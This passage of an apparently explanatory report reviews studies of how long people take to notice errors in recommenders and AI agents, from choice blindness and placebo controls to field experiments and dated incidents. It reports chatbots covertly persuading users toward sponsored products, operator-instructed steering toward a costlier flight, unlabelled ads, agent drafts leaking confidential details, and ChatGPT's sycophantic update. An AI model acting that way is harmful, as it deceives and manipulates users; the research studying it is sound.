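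*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the objection. It reports two experiments, one with colour photographs (41 people) and one with black-and-white photographs of faces (23 people). Each person made 30 choices on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of them. The swapped picture appeared for five seconds while an eye tracker measured the person's pupils, and then the person explained the choice aloud. At the end, the researchers told people about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

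| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that people picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Normal pairs that people picked out by mistake | 3% | 9% |

Ten people in the photograph experiment reported none of their swaps, but later picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People who had reported only some of their swaps often said they had suspected that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 66% of the swaps they didn't report.

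That estimate could be too high, because people who pick out a swap afterwards may not have noticed it at the time. Once they know about the trick, they can look at a pair and work out from memory that the picture they had to explain wasn't the one they liked. But 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the changes before the researchers revealed the trick. In the face experiment, the estimate may even be too low, because people later picked out only 53% of the swaps they had already reported aloud.

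Pupils widened after swaps in both experiments, whether or not people reported the swaps. This result is harder to interpret, because wider pupils show that people reacted to the swap in some way, but not that they knew what had happened. Grassi and colleagues note that Pärnamets and colleagues, a group that includes Lund researchers, found the same in 2023, which contradicts the early data that the Lund group cited in 2013. Pärnamets and colleagues attributed the widening to mental effort and concluded that people were unaware of the swaps.

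Grassi and colleagues expected people to report more swaps if they had a reason to care about their choices. They told about half the people in the photograph experiment that correct answers would improve their chances in a raffle for €50 vouchers. This made no clear difference, but the estimate was very imprecise, and both groups already described themselves as highly motivated. The similarity of the two options mattered only for faces, where people reported fewer swaps if the faces were about equally attractive. People also find unfamiliar faces hard to remember, so the early experiments may have produced low detection rates partly because they used faces.

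The Lund group's strongest reply is that people's preferences changed. If people had noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness, they would have had little reason to later choose the face they had rejected. In the 2013 experiment, those who did notice mostly went back to their original choice. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people may have knowingly changed their minds, particularly when they had found the options hard to choose between. One of their participants described a choice as 50:50. On both accounts people's preferences changed, and the disagreement is about whether they knew it at the time.

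### What makes people speak up

The share of swaps that people report at the time varies widely between experiments:

| Experiment | What people chose between | How they could object | Swaps reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues (2005) | Faces on cards | Tell the experimenter | 13% |
| Johansson and colleagues (2013) | Faces on cards | Tell the experimenter | 11% |
| Johansson and colleagues (2011) | Opinions on election issues | Tell the experimenter | 20% |
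| Strandberg and colleagues | Opinions on policies | Press "change" | 48% and 50% |
| Wu | AI answers | Write it in the justification | 9% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Photographs or faces on a screen | Say it while explaining | 56% and 60% |

An easy way to object probably helps people report a swap. In the tablet experiments, the experimenter pointed out the "change" button if someone hesitated, while Wu's participants had to raise the problem themselves in a box meant for something else. But the experiments also differed in their materials and in how long people could look, so the table can't show how much a button contributes.

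Grassi and colleagues swapped eight choices per person, and people became more likely to object as the experiment went on. In the photograph experiment, only 10 of the 41 people reported the first swap, although 31 picked it out later. One participant said, "It has happened twice now that I selected a different picture". People seem to treat the first mismatch as their own slip and start to suspect the system when it happens again, much as the sequential test described earlier rejects a model only after several disappointments.

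People's trust in the experimenter also affects how soon they suspect a swap. In Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and could press a button to say that they had chosen the other one. Partway through, some saw a fake Windows error, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. When the actor seemed incompetent, 44% of students reported the next swap, compared with 11% when he seemed competent and 13% of students who had seen no error. Marchant and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that experimenters don't make mistakes.

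By the final swap, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. In two further experiments, hearing or reading something unflattering about the researchers beforehand made people more likely to report the first swap but not the later ones. It also made them slightly more likely to report swaps that hadn't happened. If users respond to agents in the same way, someone who has just seen an assistant make an obvious mistake will check its next few choices more carefully, raise a few more false alarms, and then go back to trusting it.

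### From a swapped choice to an unexamined one

When users first see a result, they will probably notice an agent's wrong choices less often than people notice swaps, because a swap contradicts a choice the person made a few seconds earlier with both options in view. Someone who asks an agent for a nice hotel and gets a booking without comparing the options never turned that hotel down, so the booking doesn't contradict anything they remember.

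These experiments are a closer match for personal agents when the user has given a specific instruction. A traveller who asks for an aisle seat and gets a window seat is in much the same position as a participant handed the photo of the wrong face. Even then, many people let the error pass, as did most of those who got the wrong letter in Yang's experiment.

Users also have advantages that participants in these experiments lack. A user may drink the wrong coffee every morning for weeks, whereas participants see the wrong face for only a few seconds. Users can also mention a bad choice to friends, and they don't have to accuse a researcher sitting across the table. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how likely someone is to catch an error on one inspection than of how many weeks a user takes to catch it.

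People can also reject an outcome they wanted. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people did so confidently if they had reached the outcome through an incorrect action, and that this changed their later preferences. A user who remembers tapping the wrong button might similarly reject a good booking, and an agent that learns from the rejection would then have a less accurate model of the user's preferences.

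Any estimate of how long users take to notice an error depends heavily on whether the people who stay silent have noticed it. If Grassi and colleagues are right, many users will notice a wrong choice sooner than the low reporting rates suggest. Either way, the agent can't learn from an objection that its user never makes. Wu makes the same point about people who judge AI answers, since a system that records only their verdicts gets the same data whether they missed a swap or kept quiet about it. A user who sees the wrong hotel and thinks "I must have ticked the wrong box" has noticed the bad choice, but the agent will probably book a similar hotel next time.

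## Experiments that alter what a recommender or assistant says

Choice blindness experiments change what a person seems to have chosen. Other experiments alter the system's output instead, by shifting its predictions, making it respond at random or adding advertising. These are closer to everyday use because participants usually have no earlier choice to compare with the output.

### False film predictions

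When a MovieLens member rates a film, the site can show its prediction next to the scale. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested whether a false prediction would change the rating in *Is seeing believing?*. According to Sami's University of Michigan lecture *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009), the researchers randomly raised some predictions, lowered others and left the rest alone. Members' ratings moved in the same direction as the alterations, but members could also detect the systems that were manipulating predictions.

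Members can move their ratings towards false predictions and still notice that the system is inaccurate, because rating one film is a different judgment from rating the system. Members in this study repeated their earlier rating of a film only about 60% of the time, so a member can move half a star towards a false prediction without feeling that they have changed their mind. Their opinion of the system draws on many films, and if each rating moves only part of the way towards the prediction, they can still notice a gap each time.

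The version of Wald's test for numerical ratings, used earlier, gives a rough estimate of how much the pull could delay noticing. Suppose a system adds one star to every prediction, and the gaps between its predictions and a member's ratings have a standard deviation of one star. A member who was not influenced by the predictions would need about five films to notice the bias. If their ratings moved 30% of the way towards each false prediction, the average gap would shrink to 0.7 stars. They would then need about 11 films, assuming the random variation stayed the same.

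If a site stores a rating raised by an inflated prediction as the member's own opinion, it will learn from that rating, which is why Sami calls the manipulation somewhat self-sustaining. Members also rated films more consistently the second time when they saw an accurate prediction. Steady ratings are therefore weak evidence that a recommender has someone's taste right, because the person may partly be copying the prediction.

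### A mood meter that moved at random

People know their own moods at least as well as they know films. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge moved as they typed, with a caption describing it as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge actually responded at random to each longer word, with a slight drift up or down. Participants' median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

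Many of the participants had tested the gauge. One typed "father" and then "trust", and the gauge rose both times, as a random gauge would about one time in four. That participant eventually decided the gauge was wrong, but others explained its errors away. One decided they hadn't written enough for it to work. Another had described one bad event and two good ones, and called the gauge "rather accurate" because it fitted the good ones. Three seemed to believe that it could detect how they really felt, whatever they wrote, so they could take even a reading that contradicted the text as evidence that it worked.

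Some of these people noticed that a reading was wrong, but then explained it in a way that didn't fault the system. The study was only a pilot, however. Four of the 12 participants were contacts of the researchers who each tried a slightly different early version, and there was no working gauge for comparison. *The placebo effect of artificial intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction (HCI)* reports a similar result with word puzzles. People who believed that an adaptive AI was supporting them expected to do better, and they still expected this after using a system that gave them no support.

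### Settings that do nothing

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, gave people an experimental feed with controls that either worked or behaved randomly. People were more satisfied when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, with both working and random controls.

The boost to satisfaction has not replicated well. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 people browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a fake slider that shuffled them, and others had no slider. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points, whereas a fake slider in the 2018 work had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. A follow-up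 with 123 people using their own Twitter feeds also found little effect.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original slider may have been useful even when it was random. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones, whereas people in the 2025 experiment could keep scrolling. Broader evidence also suggests that having a choice is not enough to make people feel in control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a better outcome.

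A broken setting can go unnoticed even if it doesn't please users. In the 2025 experiment, 32% of people with the working slider used it, compared with 28% of those with the fake one, and the two groups were about equally satisfied with their feeds. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Hsu and colleagues measured satisfaction and feelings of control, so we don't know how many people could tell that the slider was fake. The results suggest that users can't tell whether a slider works from how much they enjoy their feed. Many real settings are even harder to check, because a button such as "see less like this" changes the feed gradually and for an unknown period.

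### Advertising in a chatbot's answers

Advertising gives an assistant a second goal besides serving the user, so an experimenter knows that some of its recommendations have nothing to do with what the user wants. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked as follows:

1. It assigned each request to one of 576 topics, such as tourist destinations.
2. It inferred the user's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation.
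3. It picked one of ten products for that topic, imitating an advertising auction.
4. It worked the product into its answer. Someone asking for a diet and exercise plan, for instance, would get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app.

The researchers divided 179 people among three chatbots: one without ads, one with unlabelled ads and one that disclosed its ads in a corner of the screen. Even in the group with the disclosure, 49% reported noticing no ads. If the three groups were about equal, that figure comes from roughly 60 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 62%.

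Many people saw the products but didn't think of them as ads. They saw that the answer mentioned a calorie-tracking app and took it for ordinary advice. They also rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, although Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that the ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks. When the researchers told people about the ads, people called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

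*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured choices as well as impressions. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a Kindle book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books.

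| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to pick them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

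Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no steering scored zero, and the scores are low mainly because few people suspected anything. When the chatbot tried to persuade people and made no effort to hide it, 22% reported steering, and they were usually right about the books (80%). The five models gave similar results.

Labelling the sponsored books hardly helped. Salvi and colleagues told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books on the screen, but detection accuracy reached only 35% and more than half of the people still picked a sponsored book. The researchers suspect that people read the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. Some people may also have known and not minded. They may have thought that a sponsored book could still be good, and not described a disclosed promotion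 as bias.

It is unclear whether these choices were wrong. After choosing, people could keep the book or swap it for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. By this measure, people valued a book the chatbot had talked them into as much as one they had found by searching. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Many of the books in the catalogue may have suited these readers equally well, or the sales pitch may have created a real liking for the book.

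### Choosing the less useful plan

People also misjudge help when nobody is trying to mislead them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using multi-step maths and trivia questions. A language model wrote two plans for each of 300 questions. The 126 participants picked the plan they expected to help them more, then had three minutes to answer the question by following one of the two, chosen at random. This let the researchers compare the plans people wanted with the ones that helped them answer quickly and correctly.

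People preferred the more helpful plan for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o was slightly better than people at predicting which plan would help them, at 59% and 56%, so consulting a model would not have helped much.

In one question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, and people had to work out how many three-pointers she averages after subtracting her other baskets. One plan totals the points before dividing by the number of games, while the other starts by calculating the points per game. Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who followed it answered correctly on the first attempt, while everyone who followed the second did. In a trivia question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, people preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one to look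 for his "major films". The phrase they preferred led five of them to an irrelevant page.

The figures of 52% and 56% may understate how well people pick the more helpful plan. Each plan had only about seven recorded attempts, so the researchers will sometimes have mistaken the less helpful plan for the better one, which pushes the agreement towards 50% however well people choose. In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, people did about as well when they happened to get the plan they had picked as when they got the other one.

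Nobody could try both plans on the same question, because they would know the answer after the first attempt. An assistant's user usually can't compare plans either, because whether another plan would have gone better is a credence quality, which the user can't check even afterwards. For example, someone who follows a poor plan for moving house may conclude that moving is exhausting rather than blame the plan.

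### Approving a draft that reveals too much

An agent that writes messages needs a model of what its user is willing to share, and with whom. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether people notice when a draft gets this wrong. Each of 300 people imagined one of six situations, such as answering their mother's message about work. They wrote their own reply, read one by an AI agent, and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The agent's reply always contained sensitive information, such as confidential details about the user's employer. The researchers listed these details only after participants had chosen, and then asked how harmful it would be to share each one.

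People's own replies included an average of 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful to share. The replies they favoured included 55.0%, if everyone who thought both replies were good is counted as accepting the agent's. The reason for counting them this way is that an agent's draft goes out unless the user objects. The figure is 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's reply are counted as accepting it.

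Just 28.3% of people both rejected the agent's reply and gave privacy as a reason. Some of the others also rejected it, but mostly for reasons such as its tone, so they avoided leaking private information only by chance. An agent that learned from those rejections might change how it writes but keep revealing the same information.

The researchers deliberately picked replies that leaked information, from models that are now old, so these results don't show how often agents leak it. The harm ratings are also open to question. In one situation, people writing their own Slack update to colleagues included 42% of the details they later called harmful. They may have changed their minds after the researchers drew attention to the risk, and some people who accepted the agent's draft could have been comfortable with it at the time. On the other hand, writing a reply first made people think about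 what they wanted to say, so someone who only has to press "send" would probably notice less.

### What makes an error easier to see

The mood meter shows that people can miss an error even when they know the subject. A film prediction is easier to check because it is a definite number on the same scale that the member uses. A prediction of five stars for a film that someone hated is plainly wrong, whereas a needle pointing slightly to the negative side can be read in many ways. Similarly, a user can more easily disagree with an assistant that says "you prefer hotels under $150" than with one that promises a hotel "to suit your style".

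Seeing an alternative helps only if the important difference is visible. Balepur and colleagues showed people both plans side by side, but the flaws often appeared only when someone tried to follow the steps. The people comparing email drafts could read the leaked details in plain words, but most overlooked them or gave them little weight because they were thinking about which message sounded better. The share of people who mentioned privacy among their concerns about such agents rose from 15% to 37% after the researchers raised the subject. So people may need to know what to look for, as well as have something to compare.

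Prices are easier to compare. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested chatbots whose operator had instructed them to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The most effective of several messages a user could write to avoid this, a short request for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. The study had no human participants, and the request changed what the models recommended, so a user wouldn't have had to detect anything. But a user who trusts the recommendation has no particular reason to ask for a table.

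Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to notice. People found the chatbot's unlabelled ads credible and liked the catchier wording in the agent's drafts. But none of these experiments gave people the same error in both polished and clumsy prose, so they can't show how much the fluency matters.

The strength of the error also matters. In the e-book experiment, the chatbot that concealed its intentions steered fewer people than the one that didn't, but fewer people reported noticing the persuasion (15%, compared with 22%). If each purchase gave an independent chance of noticing at these rates, someone who buys one book a month would take an average of between four and five months to notice the unconcealed persuasion and about seven months to notice the concealed kind.

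Those figures are only a guess, because most of these experiments lasted minutes. People browsed Hsu and colleagues' feed for 60 seconds, used the advertising chatbot for up to half an hour, and typically spent about 13 minutes on the survey about email drafts. Some people may miss the steering every time, which would make the average delay much longer. The researchers also asked people directly whether they had noticed any bias, a question ordinary users don't get after each purchase.

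Seeing the results of a choice would shorten the delay. A reader finds out within a few chapters whether a book is any good. In one of the email study's situations, a therapist posted about a patient's recovery on Facebook. In real life the patient might well see the post and complain, but the survey ended before anyone could have replied.

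## Long-running field experiments on platforms

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or days, which is too short to observe a slow response, but platforms can run longer ones. A company picks some of its users at random, gives them a better or worse version of the service for months or years, and compares their behaviour with that of users on the normal version. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute differences that emerge between the groups to the change.

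Most of these experiments changed the number of ads or notifications, or the order of posts, and few altered a preference model. They are still relevant because the companies generally didn't announce the changes, so users could only learn of them from experience, as they would with a wrong preference model.

### Extra advertising on Pandora

From June 2014 to April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora varied how many ads its listeners heard. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, report the results for almost 35 million people. Nine groups got three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with one ad in each break, two ads, or one and two in turn. A larger control group kept the usual schedule. The real differences were smaller than planned, because Pandora couldn't always fill the slots and changed only its mobile app:

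| Group | Ads heard per hour | Listening time in the final month (control group = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest ads | 2.7 | 101.8 |
| Usual schedule | 3.6 | 100 |
| Most ads | 5.0 | 97.1 |

The gap widened for about a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. In the first month, 1% more advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, the reduction was 0.07%, so a test lasting a month or two could have missed two thirds of the effect.

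A listener who counted ads could have detected the change much sooner. By the sequential test described earlier, it would take about 11 hours of listening to tell 5.0 ads an hour from 3.6, even if the ads came at random. But few people count ads, and Pandora phased the change in over six weeks in case a sudden increase was jarring.

The year-long curve doesn't mean that each listener took a year to notice. Someone who gave up on Pandora in the third month was still gone in the twentieth, so the gap would have widened even if everyone who left had noticed the extra ads on the first day. Goli and colleagues suggest that the delay also arose because people need time to perceive a change in advertising and because listening is a habit that weakens gradually. New listeners also joined throughout the experiment and had no earlier level of advertising on Pandora to compare with.

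Only about 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. Another 42% came from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from people not using it at all in the final month. So people mainly reacted by coming back less often or not at all, rather than by switching off when an ad came on. The listening records would look the same whether they had decided that Pandora had too many ads or had drifted away without thinking about it.

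The records also don't show who noticed and stayed. The group with the most ads heard 38% more ads than usual but listened only 3% less. Many of them may have been aware of the ads and thought the free music was worth hearing them.

A second experiment, on seven million Pandora listeners, ran for about 18 months from 2016. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2023) found in *Personalized Versioning* that listening took more than a year to settle, as in the first experiment, whereas purchases of the $4.99-a-month ad-free subscription settled in under six months. The subscribers had presumably noticed the ads, though perhaps not that Pandora had increased them. This suggests that people respond sooner when they know what they are reacting to, but the subscribers may simply have been the listeners whom ads annoyed most.

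The size of the effects in both experiments may be specific to a free radio service in the mid-2010s. Their most useful finding for personal agents is that people responded slowly.

Ordinary usage data would have overstated how much ads reduce listening. Advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad, so Pandora's heaviest listeners tended to run out of ads. This made it look as if fewer ads led to much more listening. Even an analysis of such data that followed the same people over 20 months overstated the effect by a factor of about three.

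### When short tests give the wrong answer

Google found a similar lag on its search pages. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied how people's willingness to click on ads changes with the ads they have seen before. This is hard to measure, because adding ads to a page also changes the number of clicks immediately. Their solution was to switch the change off again:

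1. For about three months, one group sees the normal pages and another sees altered ones.
2. Both groups then see the normal pages.
3. If the groups still click at different rates, the difference must come from what the second group saw earlier.

To track how users adapted as it happened, the researchers also showed the altered pages to a different random set of users each day. Each day's set saw the same kind of page as the long-term group, but only the long-term group was used to it.

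In ten tests of this kind, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then more slowly towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. If it covered half of the remaining distance every month, a two-week test would capture 29% of the eventual change, and a three-month test 88%.

Short tests can even favour the wrong decision. Hohnhold and colleagues note that such tests might support the idea that more ads bring in more money, which they call misguided in the long run. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and they say this was good for both users and the business. Their measurements describe whole groups of users and, like Pandora's, are not evidence that users noticed a change in their own behaviour, since someone who has learned to skip the top of the page may not know they do it.

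In a more recent example, Meta (2022) reports that Instagram switched from sending the notifications it predicted people would click to sending those that would make the most difference to their behaviour. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement. Many of the earlier notifications had apparently made no difference to how much people used the app, so Meta couldn't have learned from engagement figures alone that it was sending too many.

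In the longest experiment, Facebook has kept ads out of the feeds of a random group of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results after nine years. The researchers measured how much users valued Facebook by offering them money to deactivate their accounts. Among 53,083 users, they found no clear difference between those with and without ads. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner.

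Facebook's users almost certainly noticed the ads, so this result is better evidence that people can notice something without minding it than that they fail to notice it. It may differ from the Pandora result because people can scroll past an ad in a feed, while an audio ad interrupts the music. Some people may also find the ads useful. Neither group could easily compare its feed with the other version, so both may have come to see their own as normal.

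### Subscriptions that nobody reconsiders

A monthly subscription renews unless the customer cancels it. After the first month, the customer may never consider whether they would rather spend the money on something else. The subscription resembles an outdated preference model because each renewal relies on a decision the customer made when they may have wanted something different.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to estimate how many people would cancel a subscription if they had to decide. When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the customer usually has to give the subscription service the new details, so a subscription that used to renew automatically now ends if they do nothing. The paper uses US card payments from 2017 to 2021 to follow 635,021 subscriptions to ten large services, including entertainment, home security and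 newspapers.

The services lost an average of 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, and 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. One service lost more than 30% of its subscribers around the replacement, after losing very few in the preceding months.

To turn these figures into a rate of attention, Einav and colleagues assumed that a subscriber has a fixed chance each month of reconsidering the subscription, and certainly reconsiders it when the card is replaced. The estimated monthly chance averaged 0.18 across the ten services, and ranged from 0.045 to 0.50. The average wait is one divided by this chance:

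| Monthly chance of reconsidering | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (highest of the ten services) | 2 months |
| 0.18 (average) | 5.6 months |
| 0.045 (lowest) | 22 months |

At the average rate, about one subscriber in eleven would still not have reconsidered after a year. These are probably the closest estimates of a time to notice from any live service, though they come from a model and nobody asked the subscribers what they had noticed. The earlier calculation gave a user a 1% chance of catching any one wrong decision, compared with 18% here. An unwanted subscription is easier to catch because the charge appears on a statement and the customer only has to ask whether they still use the service. A user has no such simple question to ask about an agent's slightly wrong hotel booking.

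By the same model's estimate, inattention increases the services' revenue by 87% on average because it delays cancellations. Requiring customers to make an active choice every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue. A personal agent could similarly put an expiry date on a standing choice, such as a weekly grocery order, so that the user has to review it.

However, people may know that they no longer want a subscription and still not get around to cancelling. Einav and colleagues tested a second model, in which customers notice at once and delay only because cancelling takes effort. It fitted the data as well as the first model for half of the services and slightly less well for the rest. Strulov-Shlain points out in *Discussion*, a set of slides about the paper, that the right remedy depends on why people don't cancel.

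Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the more important cause, but call the evidence circumstantial. They cite a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average respondent spent more than three times their first estimate. This points to inattention because people who don't know what they spend can't have decided that cancelling isn't worth the trouble.

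Some of the cancellations may also have been accidental. A person who still wants their newspaper can forget to enter the new card number. About 20% of all accounts that stopped paying for at least two months eventually returned to the service. Other customers may have moved the subscription to a different card, but the researchers found little sign of a general move to other cards, since grocery purchases on the new card returned to their previous number.

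### Do feeds change what people want?

Users may never notice that an agent's original model of their preferences was wrong if those preferences move towards what the agent supplies, as they did in the simulations described earlier. Field experiments have found small or short-lived shifts in preferences, but most of these experiments have been brief.

Spotify tested personalized podcast recommendations on its home screen. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that the large effects on listening shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and in some cases disappeared. People had apparently listened to what Spotify recommended without acquiring a lasting taste for it. But Spotify soon began promoting podcasts to all its users, which could have narrowed the gap between the groups even if some people's tastes had changed.

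In experiments with political videos, recommendations changed what people watched far more than what they believed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. To control the recommendations, they used a website built to look like YouTube instead of the live service. An earlier version covering three of the experiments, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the method. Participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Some people got recommendations that mostly shared the political slant of the last video, and others got an even balance.

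In *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from CSSLab at Penn, slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but hardly affected their opinions on the issues. People watched for an average of only 23 minutes, and the researchers say their design can't rule out effects from long-term exposure or effects on unusually susceptible people.

An experiment on live X feeds found a small shift in people's feelings. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed as it loaded. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week either moved down posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic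 behaviour, or added more of them. Control groups had the extension but kept their normal feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in the United States. In surveys inside the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts and more when they saw more, but these differences had faded by the final survey. How often people visited X, liked posts or reposted them didn't change measurably, so a platform tracking only those figures would have missed the effect.

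A commentator quoted by Science Media Centre España warned against generalizing from the size of the effect, because the experiment took place during a heated election campaign and the participants' feeds were full of politics. The experiment also measured feelings towards other people, which may respond differently from tastes in music or hotels. None of these three studies shows what a year of the same influence would do. A two-degree shift could grow with further exposure, level off, or fade once the feed returned to normal, as the effects on Spotify did.

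### Asking people whether they noticed

The X experiment is unusual because Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience in any way. Most said that it hadn't, including most of those whose feeds it had changed:

| Experiment | Reported no effect, normal feed | Reported no effect, altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 76.4% | 73.4% |
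| More hostile posts | 73.7% | 72.9% |

About a quarter of people with normal feeds still reported some effect, such as a slower website or X seeming better organized. Without the control groups, about 27% of people with altered feeds would appear to have noticed the change. Subtracting the control groups' rate leaves a difference of 3.0 percentage points in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second, and chance alone could easily produce differences that small. If the two groups in the first experiment were about the same size, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about nine points.

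A few people (4.1%) said they had seen more political content, but they were spread evenly across the groups and were probably noticing the election campaign. The researchers also trained a model to guess from people's answers whether their feed had changed, and it did no better than chance.

Some of the changes were large. In the first experiment, the extension cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%, typically by pushing down 22 posts a day, but nothing on the screen showed that anything was missing. In the second experiment, people typically saw about five extra hostile posts a day, but had no reason to think that the extension had put them there.

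These people's feelings changed on average, although hardly any of them reported a change that could be traced to the experiment. This is the clearest evidence here that people can react to an altered feed without noticing that it was altered. The question was about the extension, so it may have missed people who noticed a calmer feed but thought politics had calmed down that week. Many people may also have preferred the calmer feed, in which case they failed to notice an improvement rather than an error.

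A platform could use the same method to measure how long users take to notice. It would need to keep the altered feed running and ask a new random sample from each group the question every month, since asking the same people repeatedly would make them suspicious. The first month in which the altered group's answers differed from the control group's would show when people began to notice.

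## Dated incidents and users' own accounts

Public incidents can supply dates that surveys lack. When a company changes a system on a known day and complaints follow, the time between the change and the complaints is a rough measure of how long users took to notice. Most of the incidents in this table affected many users, because few people publish the date they found an error in their own assistant.

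| What went wrong | Error began | Who noticed, and when | What gave it away | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flattered its users | 24–25 April 2025 | Users and OpenAI, by 27 April | Fawning replies | 28–29 April 2025 |
| Claude Code, a programming agent, reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | Users, by 7 April | Poorer work | 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users, date unclear | Forgetful, repetitive replies | By 20 April 2026 |
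| ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins | November 2025 | OpenAI and some users, by March 2026 | Goblins in unrelated answers | Partly, in March 2026 |
| Facebook's feed promoted posts it should have demoted | 2019, with visible effects from October 2021 | Facebook engineers, October 2021 | A surge of misinformation | 11 March 2022 |
| UltraFeedback, a dataset for training chatbots, gave bad answers top marks | October 2023 | Staff at the software company Argilla, by 1 December 2023 | Harsh critiques beside perfect scores | In progress on 1 December 2023 |
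| Sam Illingworth's research tool left out useful papers | After an instruction he wrote in 2025 went out of date | Illingworth, by November 2026 | Emails from colleagues | Undated |

### Faults that users noticed

The flattery came from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model praise users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release began on a Thursday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company started restoring the old version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints before the reversal. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it to users.

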